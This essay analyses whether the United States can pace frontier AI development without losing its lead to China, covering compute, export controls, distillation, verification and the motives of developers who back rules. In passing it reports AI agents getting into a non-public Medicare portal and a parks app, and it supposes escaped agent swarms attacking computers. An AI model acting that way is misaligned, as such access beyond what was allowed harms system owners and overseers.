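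Parrack also argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all, because racing causes accidents and accidents cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Over the summer its agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and an Australian state's parks app, among other places, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The argument probably justifies a mild limit but not a strict one. A company that loses six weeks a year to accidents works at 88% of full speed, so a limit that slowed it by 10% and prevented every accident would leave its speed almost unchanged. A 15% cap would roughly halve its speed, and having fewer accidents could not plausibly make up for that.

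Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). It could then use far more AI workers in its economy and defences, even if its models were no better than China's.

### How the compute argument could fail

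Parrack lists three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The possibility that China would pool its companies' compute should be taken seriously, because the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, while the race is between individual projects. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, with the American ones more powerful on average. If the American chips were divided equally among five companies, each would have 2.9 million, fewer than a single Chinese project using every chip in the country. If China pooled the compute of only three leading companies, the American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. Under a 15% cap,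 the American company's research would run at about half its rival's speed, and its lead would last far less than six years.

American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. They matter because China can't yet make enough good chips itself. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that, even under very aggressive assumptions about its production, Huawei would make only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies smuggle chips and rent them abroad. In November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, and blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms.

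Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares two American policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers, the gap falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to five times by 2030, or to three times if China also makes many more chips. If Washington enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales, the gap in 2027 doubles from six times to 12 times. By 2030 it could reach 17 times, or fall to five times if Chinese chip production does well.

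The table applies those changes to Parrack's figure of 3.5, again assuming that the Chinese company spends 64% of its compute on research. A cap below the percentage in the last column would make the American company's research slower than the Chinese company's.

| Situation | American company's compute advantage | Research share needed to match its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 18% |
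| Strict controls double the gap | 7 times | 9% |
| Looser controls, slow growth in Chinese chip production | 2.5 times | 26% |
| Looser controls, fast growth in Chinese chip production | 1.5 times | 43% |
| China pools three companies' compute | 1.2 times | 55% |

A legislature that wants a strict cap therefore has a strong reason to want strict export controls too. Amodei and many China hawks take this view. Their opponents answer that tighter controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Both could be right if controls widen the gap for a few years and then narrow it. Chips may not remain the scarcest input. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but China as ahead in energy.

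An accidental loss of the lead is harder to show in a table. Officials could misjudge the size of the lead because a Chinese company had kept its best model secret, or because a new training method needed much less compute. They might discover their mistake only when a Chinese company released its model.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the copiers

If American research were nearly twice as fast as Chinese research, as Parrack's figures suggest, the American lead should keep growing. Yet in late 2026 it is still probably within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023. This may be partly because the American compute advantage was smaller in earlier years. Chinese developers probably also benefit from following, which is easier than leading.

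AI Futures Project argues that a domestic limit would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse models and algorithms to steal. The essay *America First* suggests that the United States might even be able to slow the whole world's progress by itself, without a treaty, though its author admits that this is speculation without much empirical grounding.

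Most of the copying that people complain about is distillation from American models. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many such cases, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The practice is legal and common elsewhere too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

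It is much less clear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Chinese companies have also invented techniques that American companies now use.

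How much an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers depends on how much of their progress comes from copying American models. If half of it does, and American developers slow to half speed, Chinese progress would fall to about 75% of its old rate, and Chinese developers would still catch up. If the share is 20%, Chinese progress would fall only to 90%. But copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Dependence on copying is therefore better evidence that Chinese developers couldn't get far ahead than that they couldn't catch up.

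Late 2026 provides a rough test of whether Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. American companies have been trying to stop distillation, and the measured gap has widened, as one would expect if they do. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the same period, chip controls were tightening, and 祁 suspects that AI systems are now speeding up research at the American companies. Any of these could explain the wider gap.

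A badly designed limit could even help companies that copy models. During SB 27's deployment lag, a Chinese company that got access as an ordinary customer could distil the new model and benefit from it before the developer's own researchers did. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring checks on large customers during the lag.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) notes that a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a government's hackers could do much worse. Parrack cites 2024 RAND research to support his view that the leading companies aren't on track to withstand such an attack and would probably need help.

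If Chinese intelligence could steal the best American model next month, a seven-month lead would mean very little, and racing to build a better model would only give them a better model to steal. This is a good argument for slowing down, provided that companies use the time to improve security. SB 27 would permit security work during the waiting period but wouldn't require it.

### Open-weight models and companies that move

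Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. No law can recall a model once people around the world have copies. If open models kept improving at their present rate, a limit that delayed American developers by a year would stop them from building dangerous capabilities first, but someone else would have those capabilities before the year was over. The limit would delay them longer if open models turned out to depend heavily on distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models.

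American developers might also move abroad. The threat is fairly weak if the limit counts all of a company's compute, because shifting research to a data centre in another country wouldn't change the total. The company itself would have to leave, or its researchers would have to start a new one abroad. They would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the US government can refuse to license their export. Scher and colleagues also think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to this kind of research. Over a year or two, companies already operating in China are a bigger concern than a new one set up by American emigrants.

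A company could leave California more easily than it could leave the country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate their research directly. It is less clear how far California may limit research that a Texas company does in Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cramped pens, even though almost all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. But that law set a condition on sales within California, whereas a research cap would regulate what a company does in its laboratories, which could be in another state.

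Legislators could make a cap more like the pork law by applying it to any developer that sells its models in California. Most American companies would probably obey, because the state is too large a market to give up. A Chinese company with no office there could ignore the fines, and if it gave its weights away, there would be no sale to prohibit. A federal law would cover developers in Texas, but it would have the same difficulty with Chinese companies.

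### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began talking about AI in 2026. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials complained about distillation. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique, said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, and made no concrete commitments. Later that month, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators read the American interest as fear that Beijing was getting ahead.

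The September summit produced an official dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel, which doesn't require either country to slow down. The channel would help if a swarm of AI agents escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, because the second government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

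Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. These statements concern human control over machines, which both governments could maintain while developing AI as fast as possible.

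An agreement on pace would be harder, partly because of the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get one. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States defends its compute advantage. Amodei likewise wants to maintain export controls while seeking coordination.

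These positions are compatible if China agrees to a slowdown because it expects to lose otherwise. But a deal would need terms that China could accept. If the United States kept nine times as much compute as China and both countries limited research to 15% of their compute, the United States would still have nine times as much for research. China would presumably want equal amounts, or access to more chips. The United States may have to choose between keeping its whole lead and getting an agreement.

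### What an agreement would have to verify

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council and press other countries to join. They think that without worldwide enforcement, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

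The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

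It would also ban some research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today, and would need no approval. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to make a long halt last.

| Arrangement | What each country would have to verify about the other |
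|---|---|
| Incident channel | That it reports serious incidents it could have hidden |
| Human involvement in military decisions | How its armed forces actually use AI |
| Equal caps on research compute | How much compute its developers have, and what every large job is for |
| Halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | Where its chips are, that nobody uses them for banned training, and that researchers have stopped restricted work |

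Finding the chips would take supply-chain records, power-consumption data, inspections and spying. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and both governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Verifying a halt would be easier in some ways than verifying a slowdown, because inspectors would mainly have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. To enforce a research cap, they would have to judge the purpose of each experiment in a foreign company's logs, which would expose more trade secrets and leave more room for argument.

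Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and that the agreement would give up the American lead. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the incident channel could be one of these.

### How large a lead would be enough

Whether the United States can limit AI development alone without losing its lead depends mostly on how long the delay is. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would delay developers by about four months. On the most pessimistic assumption, that Chinese developers don't slow down at all, a seven-month lead would shrink to three. A 14-day wait would shorten the lead by little more than a month. The objection that a limit would hand China the lead is therefore weak against the waiting periods now under discussion, unless the lead is much smaller than it looks.

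To still be three months ahead after a one-year delay, the United States would need to start with a 15-month lead, which is longer than any Epoch has recorded since 2023. Supporters of a 15% cap have to show that Chinese developers would slow down too, either because they lack chips or because they depend on American models. The chip argument seems fairly strong as long as export controls hold and China doesn't pool its compute. Neither argument is enough for a halt of many years, which would require an agreement with China.

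CAISI could collect better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on American models without much difficulty. It could test the best Chinese models every month on private questions and compare their progress before and after American companies blocked distillation or held back a release. If Chinese progress fell by half each time, a domestic limit would clearly slow China as well. If it hardly changed, the pessimistic assumption would be roughly right.

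Chinese restraint is harder to recognise. Brookings argues that China is pursuing a different approach from an American-style race to artificial general intelligence, and the spending figures fit this. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But a country that can't get enough chips would also spend less. It would be more convincing if a Chinese developer with plenty of chips held back a strong model after it failed a safety test, or if Beijing let foreign inspectors read the logs of a large data centre. In an assurance game, evidence like this could be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

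Until then, Congress could pass a limit that loosens automatically if the measured gap falls below, say, three months in two consecutive tests. This would partly protect against losing the lead by accident, though the tests would miss a model that China kept secret. The clause would work better in a federal law than in SB 27, because California's emergency office has no intelligence agents to consult.

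## What support for rules can and cannot reveal

American developers' intentions are nearly as hard to read as China's. Several of them are asking for limits on the pace of AI while building it as fast as they can, and people draw very different conclusions from this. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that some people think superintelligence may be less than three years from being able to destroy the world. He says anyone who believes this will naturally be shocked that others who believe it are still building superintelligence at full speed. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told followers on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

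### Six readings of the same request

A developer's executives may want to be careful now but expect that in eight months, with a better model half built and a rival about to release one, they will find a reason to press on. They may also have been replaced by then. A founder who trusts himself has less reason to trust his successor, or the shareholders who buy in when the company goes public. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. If Karpf is right, a law would make Anthropic act on a concern that it might otherwise set aside.

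Another developer may be willing to hold back but think it useless to do so alone. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues this in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that a company worried about AI should stop building it whatever its rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, and then to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would pause just before superintelligence, when the models available for safety research are most capable. If a company with a two-month lead pauses for two months today, it uses up its lead on safety research with weaker models, and its less careful rivals catch up.

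A developer may also make this request because it distrusts its rivals. It thinks a joint slowdown would do a lot of good and would gladly take part, but it doesn't believe the others' promises and can't check what they do in their data centres. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did fits this explanation. The distrust may be justified. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said of that company and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

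More cynically, the developer may want rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. A company that already does what a law would require loses little from it, and Karpf suspects this is true of Anthropic. A company in the lead may also like a rule that makes everyone wait equally long, because it would keep its lead.

Or the developer may want credit for asking for a limit. Researchers like to work for a company that seems responsible, and a chief executive who calls for restraint gets respectful press coverage. The company is also unlikely to have to obey a federal limit as long as the president opposes one. Leicht remarks that it is very easy to say one would like to pace frontier AI development, and much harder to defend any of the flawed ways of doing it.

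Finally, a developer may doubt that it can control its models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a loss of control is "entirely possible" if people don't act. A developer with these doubts wants a general slowdown because it doesn't know how to make the next few generations of models safe, whoever builds them.

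### Which readings can be true together

Doubt about the models is compatible with all the other readings. It gives a developer a reason to want a slowdown, but it isn't evidence about whether the developer could carry one out. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is talking about controlling machines. People who hear this as an admission that Anthropic can't control its own pace are confusing the two senses of "control".

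Someone can also easily believe both that restraint is useless unless rivals join in and that those rivals cannot be trusted, as most of the employees who signed the July statement probably do. A developer that holds only the first belief would be satisfied with a promise from its rivals if it believed them, but one that distrusts its rivals will want inspectors.

Doubting one's own will is harder to combine with these two, because a developer can't be sure that it would slow down if its rivals did and also suspect that it wouldn't. But in a company with thousands of employees, people can disagree about what the company would do. The chief executive may be confident that it would slow down, while the head of a safety team, who has seen it launch on schedule three times with tests unfinished, is not.

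The two most cynical explanations for a developer's support of a bill conflict more than their proponents seem to notice. A developer that wants to burden its rivals needs the bill to pass, while one that wants praise without having to accept the limits is better off if it fails. Critics who accuse a company of both motives should decide whether they expect it to lobby for the bill or against it.

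Self-interest and sincerity, on the other hand, are quite compatible. Someone who owns a fire-alarm factory can be truly afraid of fires.

### Racing while asking for a rule

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers get 1 each if both race and 3 each if both pace. If its rival is racing, a developer setting only its own speed gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing, so it races. A binding rule would apply to both companies, so the same developer would get 3 with the rule and 1 without it, and it backs the rule. Racing while supporting the rule is consistent because both decisions follow from the same payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed the same pattern in hockey players who went without helmets but wanted a rule making everyone wear them.

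A developer that behaves like this shows that it doesn't expect to slow down alone, at least under present conditions. This doesn't show that its concern is false, because the outcome scored 1 may include a serious chance of catastrophe, which would be a good reason to prefer the outcome scored 3. It also doesn't show a weak will, because a developer with perfect self-control would make the same choice.

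Most of the evidence comes from the developer's racing, though. A developer that would pace whatever happened also gains from a rule, and gains more, because its payoff rises from 0 to 3. From support alone, we could conclude very little about whether a developer would hold back without a rule.

Amodei's September plan is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma would predict. Anthropic committed alone to the smaller sacrifice, admitting evaluators. For limits on speed, Amodei asked for coordination, so that developers would get the extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes clear that Anthropic doesn't intend to bear the whole burden itself. Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely doesn't change this, because he believes it can.

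A developer can be consistent and still be wrong to race. The game includes only the developers' payoffs, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt aren't developers. Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's careful plan and openly nationalist talk about winning the race amount to the same thing in practice. Both rest on the claim that the speaker's side is good and should therefore build powerful AI before anyone worse does, which every developer can say about itself.

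A developer could also pause temporarily. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company announce a pause in capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The payoffs suggest this could be worth trying. One round of pacing alone lowers the developer's payoff by 1. If the rival then follows and neither cheats, each later round gives the developer 2 more than racing would. With four later rounds, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above one in eight.

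A developer that sincerely thinks restraint is useless unless others join should therefore want to test that belief. On Alexander's argument, it has one reasonable excuse not to, which is that it might lose a short lead during the test. A company six months ahead can spend a month on a test and keep most of its lead, but a company three weeks ahead can't.

Irving also gives a reason to doubt promises to slow down if others do. Such a promise sounds easier to give than a promise to pause, but to keep it, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why. Irving writes that this is "not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on." A developer that has promised to slow down once others verifiably do can usually find something wrong with the verification.

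### How far support should move an estimate

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a developer would not restrain itself without a law, before it has said anything about regulation. Suppose also that developers who would not restrain themselves support rules 80% of the time, because a rule would give them a slowdown they can't manage alone. Finally, suppose that developers who would restrain themselves support rules only 60% of the time, because some of them think a law is unnecessary or fear a clumsy one.

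Out of 100 developers, 50 would then be of each kind. Of the 50 that wouldn't restrain themselves, 40 back rules, as do 30 of the 50 that would. If a developer backs rules, the chance that it wouldn't restrain itself is therefore 40 in 70, or 57%, which is only seven points higher than before its support was known. The increase depends on the ratio of 80 to 60, so support rates of 40% and 30% would give the same answer.

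These percentages are invented, and self-restraining developers may in fact be more likely to support rules, because a developer that slows down alone gains more from a rule than one that races. If we swap the two rates, support lowers the estimate to 43%. Under the original rates, 10 developers that wouldn't restrain themselves and 20 self-restraining ones refuse to back rules, so a refusal would lower the estimate to 33%. Hardly anyone thinks that a company that fights all regulation is unusually self-restrained, so the original rates probably make supporters look less self-restrained than they are.

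A costly act can change the estimate much more. Suppose a developer that has backed rules also delays its next model by three months, at considerable expense and without being legally required to. Suppose also that half of the self-restraining developers would do this, and a tenth of the others.

| What the developer does after backing rules | Would not restrain itself | Self-restraining | Chance that it would not restrain itself |
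|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet known | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Delays its model at great cost | 4 | 15 | 21% |
| Could have delayed it, but doesn't | 36 | 15 | 71% |

If the delay required so little sacrifice that 40% of the developers that wouldn't restrain themselves were willing to accept it, 16 of them would delay along with the 15 self-restraining ones, and the estimate would be 52%. That is hardly different from the estimate based on the endorsement alone.

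Further endorsements from the same company add almost no evidence either, because a company that backs one bill for publicity will back the next for the same reason. Treating five endorsements as independent evidence would wrongly raise an estimate from 50% to 81%.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of a commitment device. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he describes binding oneself as making one decision now to make a certain later decision more likely. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer toward the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Schelling's essays on self-command study everyday examples, such as a person who puts the alarm clock across the room because he knows he will turn it off and go back to sleep if he can reach it from bed.

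Someone who uses such a device admits a weakness but also shows foresight. If a developer wants a law for this reason, we should conclude that it expects to be tempted and cares enough now to do something about it, since a developer with no concern for safety would have no reason to bind itself.

Schelling observed that a person can't make an enforceable promise to himself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. The same is true of a company, so it needs somebody else to hold it to its promise. A law could do this, but a developer could also sign a contract with a charity or a university, agreeing to forfeit $5 billion if it used a new model for AI research within 60 days of finishing it. If breaking the promise would earn the company $2 billion, the contract would deter it whenever the chance of discovery was above 40%. Such a contract restricts only one company,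 so it raises far less of an antitrust problem than a pact between competitors.

A contract that bound only the developer signing it would be a good way to tell these two explanations apart. A developer that mainly doubted its own resolve would find the contract attractive, while one that thought restraint was useless alone would refuse, because the contract would slow it down without restricting its rivals. Developers have mostly asked for laws that bind everyone, which fits worries about competitors better than worries about their own resolve.

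Elster came to doubt that Ulysses was a good model for politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recognised that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. A chief executive who asks Congress to slow AI development is asking it to restrict his competitors as well as his own company, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these he wants.

### When talk is informative

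A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, depending on what the speaker wants. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows something and makes such a statement about it, and another party hears it and makes a decision that affects both.

Suppose the danger from AI lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and only the developer knows the level. The legislature wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger deserves, while the developer wants it 0.1 laxer. A precise report from the developer would be worthless, because the developer would always understate the danger. It can credibly choose between at most two messages, "fairly safe" and "dangerous", and it will say "dangerous" only if the level is above 0.7. A legislature that hears this warning should then estimate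 the danger at 0.85.

Now suppose the developer would like the rule to be 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. It will say "dangerous" whenever the level is above 0.3, so the legislature should estimate only 0.65 when it hears the same word as before. If the developer's preferred rule differs from the legislature's by 0.25 or more in either direction, the legislature can learn nothing from what the developer says.

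Legislators have a reason to care about a developer's motives, even if they are interested only in how dangerous AI is. A warning from a company that regulation would hurt should worry them more than the same warning from a company that would benefit.

When a company endorses a bill, its expected cost is the amount by which the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by what the law would cost the company. Suppose the law would cost it $10 billion. If the endorsement raises the chance of passage by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the president will veto the bill anyway, the expected cost is $10 million. In a legislature where it adds five percentage points, the expected cost is $500 million. Support for SB 27 in California should therefore count for more than support for a federal speed limit during Trump's presidency, and statements made after the midterms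 somewhat more than those made before.

### What makes a signal costly enough

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how doing something difficult can reveal what words can't. In his example, employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find education easier. If graduates earn enough extra to make a degree worthwhile for able people but not for the rest, only able people will get one. Employers can then identify able applicants by their degrees, even if the education teaches nothing.

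An act can show which kind of developer is behind it only if it costs one kind more than the other. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth $1 billion, and a month's delay costs a careless developer $500 million. The same delay costs a careful developer only $200 million on balance, because it values the safety work it can do in that time. A delay of up to two months doesn't show that a developer is careful, since a careless one could profitably imitate it. Only a careful developer would gain from a delay of between two and five months. Beyond five months, even the careful developer would lose more than the reputation is worth.

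If the reputation were worth $3 billion, say because it helped the company win government contracts, a careless developer would delay for up to six months to get it. A three-month delay would then no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. As pacing becomes more popular with voters, customers and recruits, developers will have to give up more to show that they are careful.

A company's act can look like better evidence of its character than it is. A company with a long lead loses less by waiting, so its delay may show only that it is comfortably ahead. A company may also be late for technical reasons and call it prudence. And an act isn't evidence of character if the company had no choice about it. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways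 that aren't obvious.

The money a developer gives up to slow AI is better evidence of whether it is serious than the length of the delay it achieves. Lifland estimates that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He expects that a 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If a company gave up $2 billion in sales for a three-day delay, it would have chosen an inefficient way to slow AI, but we could be fairly confident that it was serious about doing so.

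Individuals can send costly signals too. Coxon gave up a job at one of the best-paying companies in the world rather than contribute to what he saw as a race. His decision is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right. Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed. On Alexander's view, staying doesn't necessarily make Hubinger less sincere, because the plan to use a lead well depends on good alignment researchers working inside the leading companies.

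### Rules that cost rivals more

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices has to lose money first. If it can raise their costs instead, it benefits immediately, whether or not they stay in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the company that wanted it almost nothing. They also note that companies sometimes use politics to impose costly rules on their rivals and possibly even on themselves.

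Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. A rule is profitable for the dominant firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. That happens when

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in the firm's average cost > 1 + *e* ÷ [(1 − *s*) × *r*]

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and *r* measures how strongly the rivals expand when it does. With a share of one half, *e* of 1 and *r* of 2, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule must cost the rivals more than twice as much per unit. If it adds $3 to their costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, the price rises by $1.50, and the firm makes 50 cents more on everything it sells. If customers hardly respond to price, with *e* at 0.2, the rule needs to cost the rivals only 1.2 times as much.

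This is a serious possibility for any rule that applies to companies of all sizes. A required inspection programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion and 10% at one with sales of $500 million. Salop and Scheffman point out that a large enough rise in average costs can drive small firms out of a market and discourage new ones from entering.

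It is a much worse explanation of support for SB 27. The bill exempts small developers, so it would not directly raise their costs. In this model, a large developer that backed the bill would raise its own costs and leave more of the market to start-ups. The developer might still gain on another large developer that depended more heavily on research.

Salop and Scheffman also find that a rule that burdens every firm equally can raise the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter. A limit on the pace of AI development may have a similar effect. Suppose three developers each spend $20 billion a year on research, and half of that only keeps each one level with the other two. A common limit that let them all stop spending that half would save each of them $10 billion a year without changing their order. A developer that supported a limit to get these savings would fit Sacks's complaint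 about a cartel better than the usual complaint about crushing small competitors, and it need not wish its rivals any harm.

Amodei has responded to the accusation of regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down and ends in capture, while people outside that bubble think it restrains corporate power and helps ordinary people. He considers both views too simple because the result depends on the regulation's content. He added that Anthropic, itself a frontier AI company, tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Anyone can partly check this by reading a bill's thresholds to see which companies it exempts. But a rule that applies to every frontier company can still hurt some more than others, so the thresholds don't settle whether Anthropic would gain an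 advantage over OpenAI.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave this kind of politics its best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He had begun reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that representatives of the affected industries didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

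Yandle's explanation is that successful regulations often have two groups of supporters. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the bars are shut. Yandle adds that regulators are also happy because the law is easy to administer. Regulators tend to like simple rules that treat everyone alike, even expensive ones, because such rules require fewer decisions and have "a false ring of fairness". A research cap set at the same percentage for every large developer would appeal to them for the same reasons.

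Yandle reported in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that other scholars had used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. An economist who had served in several administrations wrote in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, but that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically with the administration. A company's choice of argument may therefore be better evidence of who holds office than of what the company believes. Yandle has since applied the theory to AI regulation in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, a piece for Reason.

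AI developers are hard to classify under the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, because the same company, or even the same person, may be both. The theory also explains why a rule gets passed but leaves open whether the rule is any good. The harm from Sunday drinking didn't depend on who profited from the ban. And if we call everyone who might profit a bootlegger, the label is useless, because almost every large AI company could profit from some rule.

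A bootlegger wants the bars closed on Sundays, but he doesn't want the sheriff to have more money for finding stills. A developer with the same motive would support limits in general but resist the clauses that would let someone enforce those limits against it.

### Telling the readings apart

The table shows how a developer would probably behave under each explanation for its support. It leaves out doubt about control over the models, because a developer with any of the other motives might also have that doubt.

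| Reading | Slows down before a law | Accepts inspection first | Backs the rules that bind it hardest | Opposes strong versions in private | Keeps its position both ahead and behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts its own will | Only if it can bind itself | Yes | Yes | No | It tries to |
| Thinks restraint alone useless | At most briefly, as a trial | Yes | Yes, if they bind rivals too | No | Yes |
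| Distrusts its rivals | Only with proof that they have slowed | Yes, if rivals do too | Yes, with inspection | No | Yes |
| Wants to hurt its rivals | No | Yes, if it already meets the standard | No | Yes, where they would hurt it | No |
| Wants credit at no cost | Only if it is cheap | Only light inspection | Yes, until they might pass | Yes, once they might pass | Until support becomes expensive |

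It is impressive when a developer slows down before a law requires it, but not doing so proves little, because every row of the table gives a developer some reason to wait. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer Anthropic's real plan from its conduct. CA23 thinks the company means to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. But a company that cared only about winning would behave the same way until the pause was due. Outsiders couldn't tell which kind of company Anthropic was until then, when CA23 expects it to have less than a month of lead left.

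A company gives up less by accepting inspection than by slowing down, so accepting inspection is weaker evidence of restraint. If the inspectors may publish what they find and the company can't dismiss them, accepting inspection is good evidence that the company isn't seeking unearned credit. It is only weak evidence that the company doesn't want to hurt rivals, since a company that already passes inspection may want everyone else to face it.

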